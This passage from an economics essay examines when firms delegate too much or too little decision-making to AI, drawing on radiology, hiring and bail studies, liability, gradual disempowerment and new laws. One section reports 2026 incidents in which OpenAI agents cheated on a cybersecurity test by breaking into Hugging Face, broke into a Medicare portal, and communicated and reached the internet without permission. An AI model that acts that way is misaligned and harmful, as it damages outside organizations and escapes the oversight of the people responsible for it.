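The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. If an ambiguous shadow raises both the radiologist's and the AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the AI's prediction adds little, but the radiologist counts it as new evidence. As a result, the AI helped when its prediction was confidently negative and did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects canceled out on average.

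The best arrangement was therefore to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a radiologist costs $10 per patient, and calculate who should check for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. If missing it costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If missing it is extremely costly, radiologists should handle only about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI tools that US regulators approve for clinical decisions typically assist doctors instead of working alone, but assisting doctors was rarely the best use of AI in this experiment.

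These results support delegating many diagnoses to AI, but not all. The AI was a 2019 system that used only the image, and it might be worth delegating more to a newer one that also used the clinical history. On the other hand, radiologists might learn to use AI better with more training or practice than the experiment gave them.

### Recruiters who underestimated AI interviews

Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) is a field experiment with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. The two economists randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. The firm received 70,884 applications, and the main comparison covers 53,660 of them, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026),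 a review of AI in hiring.

The firm's recruiters expected the AI to conduct worse interviews and to produce fewer offers and lower retention. The table shows what happened.

| Outcome | Change with an AI interviewer, among all applicants | Change among those who accepted an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | +12% (from 8.70% to 9.73%) | – |
| Started the job | +18% | +6% |
| Stayed at least a month | +17% | +6% |

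Random assignment deals with the selection problem here, because the first column counts everyone assigned to each kind of interviewer, hired or not. The people who accepted offers were more likely to stay, which suggests that recruiters weren't making the extra offers by lowering their standards. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version also finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5 percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The experiment covers one provider and one kind of job, and Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after it ended. The firm delegated only the interview to AI, and people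 still chose whom to hire. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experienced staff can underestimate AI than that firms should let AI choose their employees.

*Better Together* (2025) tests AI interviews that also produce a report for the recruiter. Only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed the 30-to-40-minute interview, and those who did may have wanted the job more. To rule out motivation as an explanation, one of the paper's two experiments varies only what recruiters see about the same applicants. That experiment drew 4,323 applications for four real jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed the interview.

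### When a person and an AI do worse together

The radiology result fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations often fell short in decision tasks and were more promising in creative ones. They also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI.

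People who are worse than an AI at a task may also be bad at telling when it is wrong, which would explain why letting them overrule it can lower accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI was right 73 percent of the time alone and less often when people made the final decision.

However, the better of the two working alone is a demanding benchmark. Suppose a loan officer alone decides 60 percent of applications correctly, an AI alone 75 percent, and the two together 70 percent. A bank that relies on the officer would gain ten correct decisions in every 100 by giving her the AI, but a bank that already relies on the AI would lose five by giving her the final say. AI has improved at many tasks since the experiments ended in 2023, so more organizations may now be in the second bank's position.

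Keeping a person in the process therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. Where the AI is more accurate, an organization may do better if people decide only the kinds of cases they handle well, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, instead of approving every decision. But these experiments measure performance on individual tasks, not the value of having someone who can correct the system's goal or switch it off.

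### Why people and firms hold back

One reason firms delegate too little is that rivals can learn from the first firm's trial of an AI system without paying for it. Suppose a trial costs a bank 50 and has a 40 percent chance of showing that the system works, in which case it would save each of five banks 100. A bank that runs the trial expects to gain 40 and spend 50, so it waits for another bank to go first. Yet the five banks together would gain an average of 150 from a single trial, after its cost. This externality runs in the opposite direction from the Layoff Trap's, and it would justify a subsidy for experiments whose results become public. PSG took the risk of running a large trial, and its competitors can now read the results.

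People also lose confidence in algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues named this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper, and Agarwal and colleagues compare it to radiologists' tendency to give AI too little weight. Distrust is reasonable when an error shows that the algorithm is worse than the person thought, but not when the person makes more errors herself.

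The selection problem can make distrust of algorithms hard to correct. If a manager follows a hiring test and the new employee quits, she sees the test's mistake. If she rejects an applicant the test recommended, she never learns that the applicant would have done well. She can therefore see the test's mistakes for years while missing most of her own.

Employees may also guard their discretion because they enjoy it, want to favor certain people, or fear losing their jobs if the firm no longer needs their judgment. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken. Their result doesn't separate self-interest from honest error, and the remedies differ. Better feedback might help a mistaken manager, whereas a self-interested one would need different incentives or less discretion.

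Liability can discourage delegation even when everyone knows the AI is better. Suppose radiologists miss 3 dangerous findings in every 1,000 patients and an AI misses 2. If a hospital pays $200,000 for each finding a radiologist misses and $400,000 for each one the AI misses, using the AI raises its expected payments from $600,000 to $800,000 per 1,000 patients. Keeping the radiologists is therefore better for the hospital's owners, but it is too little delegation from society's point of view because one more dangerous finding is missed per 1,000 patients.

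But following an algorithm can also protect a decision-maker from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compares bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, possibly because judges expected less blame if a released defendant committed a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in misconduct.

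People can also overrule an algorithm too rarely. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that US immigration officers used when deciding whom to detain. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release and began recommending detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to overrule those recommendations, and their supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases that officers approved.

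### Goals the algorithm doesn't measure

Any study that scores decisions by the outcome an algorithm predicts gives the algorithm an advantage. A manager who hires someone likely to leave early may have wanted a quality that the hiring test doesn't measure. Judges may care about the severity of a crime or about racial inequality as well as the risk of another offense.

This objection is weakest for Angelova and colleagues' study, because the law in that city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the three economists counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offenses, and when they split defendants by race and age. Some judges may still have been pursuing a goal the law doesn't allow. If so, they were failing at their legal duty, but not necessarily because they predicted badly.

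An average can also hide harm to particular groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service that covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. Outcomes looked equal overall, but there were disparities by salary and age.

Better average decisions are also weak evidence about rare, large failures. Even if no catastrophe occurred in 37,855 independent decisions, the size of the bail sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 12,600. Suppose an algorithm prevents 2.4 ordinary failures in every 100 decisions. Catastrophes at a rate of 1 in 12,600 would cancel that benefit if each did as much harm as about 300 ordinary failures. Failures may also not be independent. A faulty update to a shared algorithm could affect every case in the city at once, while 62 judges are unlikely to start making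 the same mistake on the same day.

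## Which results carry over to judgment and control, and which do not

Most models of excessive automation start with a worker who loses income, but a firm can delegate a decision without cutting anyone's pay. The table compares the main reasons firms automate or delegate too much, and its last row covers firms that delegate too little.

| Cause of the wedge | Who bears the cost | Must a worker lose income? | Can the firm notice and reverse it? | What corrects it |
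|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on labor than on machines | The public budget | Yes, total employment must fall | It can rehire, but the machine is profitable | More equal taxes |
| Displaced workers can't borrow | Displaced workers | Yes | It can slow down, but has no reason to | Loans, payments or slower automation |
| Jobs that pay above the market | Workers who lose the extra pay | Yes | It can rehire, but would have to pay the extra again | Wages that can fall, or a tax on automating such jobs |
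| Layoffs reduce rivals' sales | Workers and rival firms | Yes | It sees sales fall, but loses money by cutting back alone | A tax on each automated task |
| Juniors learn less | Juniors and their future employers | Not at first | Only years later, when experts are scarce | Loans or subsidies for training |
| Skills fade as people rely on AI | Workers, owners and sometimes customers | No | Slowly, because output rises at first | Practice without AI, and bonuses tied to staff skills |
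| Misjudging what a machine costs or can do | The firm | No | Within months at Tesla, but not for years at GM | Better accounting, and keeping experienced staff |
| Harm the firm doesn't pay for | Outsiders | No | It has little reason to look | A charge equal to the actual harm |
| Paying people to check reliable AI is expensive | The firm and anyone its errors harm | No | It can restart checks, but at the same high cost | Bonuses for catching planted errors |
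| Less guilt or blame | Whoever the decision harms | No | It may prefer not to | Equal responsibility for human and AI decisions |
| Distrust of AI, or heavier liability for its errors | The firm or the public | No | Rarely, because it doesn't see what the AI would have achieved | Trials, equal liability, or letting AI decide some cases alone |

### When AI takes over a decision and nobody loses a job

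Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide which loans to approve, and moves its loan officers to advising customers at the same pay. The bank owes the same payroll tax as before, so that tax gives it no reason to prefer the AI. A tax break for software could still lead it to choose the AI if the decision were close. Payroll tax would also favor the AI if using it let the bank grow without hiring more officers.

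No officer loses pay that she couldn't earn elsewhere, so the bank doesn't profit at her expense. She also doesn't need to borrow to get through a few years of low income. In the Layoff Trap's formula, this is the case where workers recover all their pay, so rivals lose no sales and the wedge is zero. These effects would return only if officers' pay later fell, for example because the bank stopped giving raises to people who no longer made decisions.

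One problem involving worker rent would remain, because a bank can stop checking a reliable AI system and so avoid paying reviewers large bonuses, without cutting anyone's existing pay.

The problems of lost training and fading skills also remain. Officers who advise customers get no practice at judging applications, and trainees may never learn to judge them. Ide's model of lost training already assumes that every novice has a job. These losses matter if people will still have to decide difficult cases or take over when the AI fails.

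The bank may also ignore harm to outsiders, whether or not its staff are harmed. Suppose every officer keeps her job and pay. The software costs $200,000 a year and frees officers' time worth $300,000 in their new work, so the bank gains $100,000. If the AI wrongly refuses 50 more applicants a year than the officers did, and each loses $3,000, applicants lose $150,000 and society is $50,000 worse off.

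The same reasoning can show that a firm delegates too little. If the AI wrongly refuses 50 fewer applicants, those 50 gain $150,000 in total. The bank would reject this software at a price of $350,000, although buying it would leave society $100,000 better off.

A manager can also feel less guilty about harming applicants when software refuses them, whether or not her staff keep their jobs. The officers may be worse off in ways their pay doesn't show. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a study of manufacturing with AI in which workers' sense of influence over the AI's decisions was the strongest predictor of their wellbeing. In the paper's own model, firms may rationally give workers too little authority over decisions.

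The economy-wide estimates for taxes, borrowing limits and worker rents depend on causes that disappear in this test, so we can't use them to tell how much firms over-delegate when nobody loses income. If the bank also dismissed its officers, those causes would apply along with the ones that remain in the test.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a welding robot, which can malfunction but has no aims, an AI agent works toward an objective that may differ from what its owner wants, and it may take steps that nobody asked for. *Post-AGI Economies* measures the gap between the agent's objective and the welfare of the person it acts for. When one agent delegates to another, the gaps add up. Suppose a loan is worth 2 to a bank's owner and 5 to a manager whose bonus depends on sales, and the manager delegates the decision to an AI system with a growth target, which scores the loan at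 9. The manager adds 3 to the gap and the AI adds 4, so the AI's score is 7 above the loan's value to the owner. Gaps in opposite directions would partly cancel.

Economists have long studied this problem in human employees, but the main models of excessive automation leave it out. Jakub Growiec, an economics professor, writes that economists usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands. This is one economist's impression, but the task model is consistent with it.

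The size of the losses also differs. So-so automation wastes a little money on each machine, and a firm can measure the waste. Delegating decisions may instead save money almost every time but occasionally cause an enormous loss. Suppose each delegated decision saves $5 but has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $20 million loss. The average loss is $20 per decision, so delegating costs $15 more than it saves. Yet over 100,000 decisions, the firm would have about a 90 percent chance of saving $500,000 without ever seeing the loss.

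Authority also has no market price or natural unit. A firm can compare an hour of labor with an hour of machine time, and a government can tax either. But if a bank lets AI set its minimum credit score once a year, and that score settles 10,000 applications, the bank could be said to have delegated either one decision or 10,000. A tax on each delegated decision could encourage the bank to hand over a few broad decisions instead of many narrow ones, which might give the AI more control.

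Lost control may also be hard to regain, whereas firms in the basic task model can rehire at no cost. Suppose a lending system has an 80 percent chance of working well and gaining the bank 10 a year. Otherwise it works badly and costs the bank 10 a year and borrowers 20. After one year, the bank learns whether the system works well.

If officers can overrule the decision, they prevent nine years of losses over a decade in the bad case. On average, the power to overrule is worth 54 to society (0.2 × 9 × 30) but only 18 to the bank (0.2 × 9 × 10). If keeping officers ready to take over costs 30, the bank will give up that power, even though keeping it would be better for society. This can happen even if no worker loses income and the bank judges its own profits correctly.

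### Gradual disempowerment and the replies to it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that many small transfers of authority could add up to a much larger loss of human influence over society, even if AI improves only step by step and no system tries to seize power. Machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship, so organizations and individuals would keep choosing them.

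Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* restates the core of the argument, which is that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because people are useful to them. A government that needs skilled taxpayers, for example, has a reason to educate its citizens and keep their support. If human thinking stops being useful, such reasons weaken, and we should expect these institutions to serve people less well.

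This is a claim about an externality. A bank that delegates lending to AI gets the savings, but it also makes the economy slightly less dependent on human judgment, which reduces everyone's influence. People can lose influence without losing income. A loan officer who keeps her salary after AI takes over her decisions has little bargaining power, because a strike would hardly affect the bank's lending.

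Delegation alone doesn't make the loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

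Economists have replied to parts of this argument, though not always to Kulveit and colleagues by name. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that it "may be too fatalistic" to fear that democracy and welfare states would fail once people's labor was worth little. They reason that nearly every developed country already supports many people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. That is good evidence that governments support at least some people whose work they don't need. But those governments still depend on the work of most other adults, so the example doesn't show what would happen if they needed almost nobody's work.

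Trammell and Ho note that if a few people controlled most capital, they might gain undue political influence, which would harm everyone else. One possible response is to give citizens voting shares in companies as well as cash. At the extreme, each citizen could own equipment with a switch to shut it down, which would give them power similar to what workers now have when they strike.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, another economist, Brian Albrecht, disputes the premise that capital will take over nearly all income. By most estimates, firms don't easily substitute machines for workers. If machines became 10 percent cheaper relative to wages and firms used only 5 percent more of them per worker, spending on machines would fall relative to wages, and labor's share of income would rise. But estimates from past technologies may not hold for AI that can do whole jobs. Even if people kept their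 share of income, AI could still make more of the decisions.

A joint statement by economists in July 2026 warned of large-scale job displacement but didn't mention loss of control. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the organizers kept the statement vague to win broad agreement, so the omission doesn't show that the signatories reject the wider argument.

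*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes rather than an economist's reply, challenges the argument more directly. It points out that people would still own capital when their labor was worth little, and could use AI to invest it. It predicts that power will become concentrated among a few people, but argues that they would be unlikely to let themselves be disempowered if their AI systems did what they wanted. It adds that handing decisions to such systems could even be an improvement, because people are often selfish or incompetent, and that a gradual problem would give society time to respond.

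Defenders of the argument answer that AI can do what its owner asked and still take resources out of human control. Suppose a philanthropist creates a foundation to advance science, puts AI in charge because people would be less reliable, and tells it to reinvest everything it earns. The AI follows its instructions, but no living person receives the income or can redirect it. It is uncertain whether such arrangements could ever control much of the economy. The models of excessive automation don't test this, because none includes governments that become less responsive as people become less useful.

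### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

Two incidents in 2026 show that AI agents can harm organizations that never chose to use them. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

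OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. This harmed Hugging Face and, by OpenAI's account, didn't even improve the agents' scores.

The direct harm in Australia appears small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still had to set up a taskforce and launch a forensic investigation.

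Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day on its review. Paying for the review gives OpenAI a reason to prevent such incidents, but the affected organizations also have to check and repair their systems.

OpenAI was slow to notice the June breach and to report it. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, but the company didn't email the agency that runs Medicare until September 10. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without that email.

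In late May, an OpenAI team had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs like this. Even a firm with technical expertise and a strong motive to spot its agents' errors may therefore fail to spot them in time.

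These incidents are much weaker evidence that firms using AI delegate too much. Both happened during OpenAI's testing, with agents that had fewer safeguards than its released products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards in those products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. Even if that claim is too optimistic, a bank using a released product faces a different risk from a developer testing a model's ability to hack.

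The agents also gained access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. Such a failure of containment can happen even when a firm has delegated only a narrow task. OpenAI did choose how closely to restrict and monitor its tests, and it may have accepted more risk than was best for society because outsiders bore some of it. But judging that choice would require weighing the harm against what the tests taught OpenAI about making its models safer.

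OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of training and test runs for misbehavior, so the breach isn't a typical example of what agents do. To find out whether banks or hospitals delegate too much to AI, researchers would need to compare the benefits and harms of the AI's ordinary decisions with those of the decisions people would otherwise make.

### Remedies that act on decisions

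A tax on replaced workers would collect nothing from the bank that keeps its staff. SB 951, a California law on layoff notices, has the same limit. From January 2027, it will require employers to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff, and which jobs and technologies are involved, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. These disclosures may help workers and researchers track displacement, but the law doesn't cover decisions handed to AI without layoffs.

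Liability applies however many people a firm employs, because it charges the firm for the harm its decisions cause. It works poorly when victims don't know what happened. If a $100,000 harm is discovered only one time in five, a firm that must pay full compensation expects to pay $20,000 on average. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which would help if firms detected the incidents and reported them. OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome such a rule.

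Liability also fails when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $10 million, so its expected payment is only $10,000. Compulsory insurance for the full amount could correct this, because the premium would be about $1 million a year. An insurer might charge less to firms that keep good records and employ staff who can shut the system down, which would give firms a reason to keep the power to overrule the AI.

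But insurers have little data for pricing rare AI failures. A fault in a widely used model could also produce claims from many customers at once, so insurers might refuse to cover the largest losses. If they charged every firm the same premium, a careful firm would gain nothing from its care.

Courts also have to decide who is responsible when an AI agent does something nobody told it to do. Australia's taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke the law and whether existing law suits such cases, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, with a human owner and its own assets, through which AI agents would act. That could make it easier to identify who should pay. The paper acknowledges that non-economic kinds of disempowerment would need political remedies.

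Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars organizations from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. There are exceptions, such as when a person gives explicit consent, but they can then ask for a human to review the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The rule may therefore still apply to a bank whose loan officers just approve whatever the score implies.

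California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, mainly restricts how employers fire and discipline people. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can't use a result the reviewer doesn't corroborate. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to. The law also bans employers from using automated systems to infer an employee's legally protected status, or to predict that an employee will exercise a legal right and punish her for it.

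The law could affect many employers. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90 percent of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated management, though that figure doesn't show how many use one to dismiss people. In 2025, Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the bill that would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments.

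Requiring evidence makes the review more than a signature, but the reviewer may still stop looking closely if the system is nearly always right, which is the problem Bastani and Cachon identified. An employer could also choose a reviewer who rarely disagrees with it. Liability for wrongful dismissals would give employers a stronger reason to make the review work. Compulsory review could keep people in practice when liability alone would not persuade a firm to pay for it.

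Human review can also lead to worse decisions. Another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. This protects patients if the AI makes more mistakes than doctors do, or occasionally makes much worse ones. But it could also prevent AI from deciding many cases alone, the arrangement that worked best in Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment. A charge for harm would fall as AI made fewer mistakes, but hospitals would have to keep paying for required review even if doctors began to introduce more errors than they caught.
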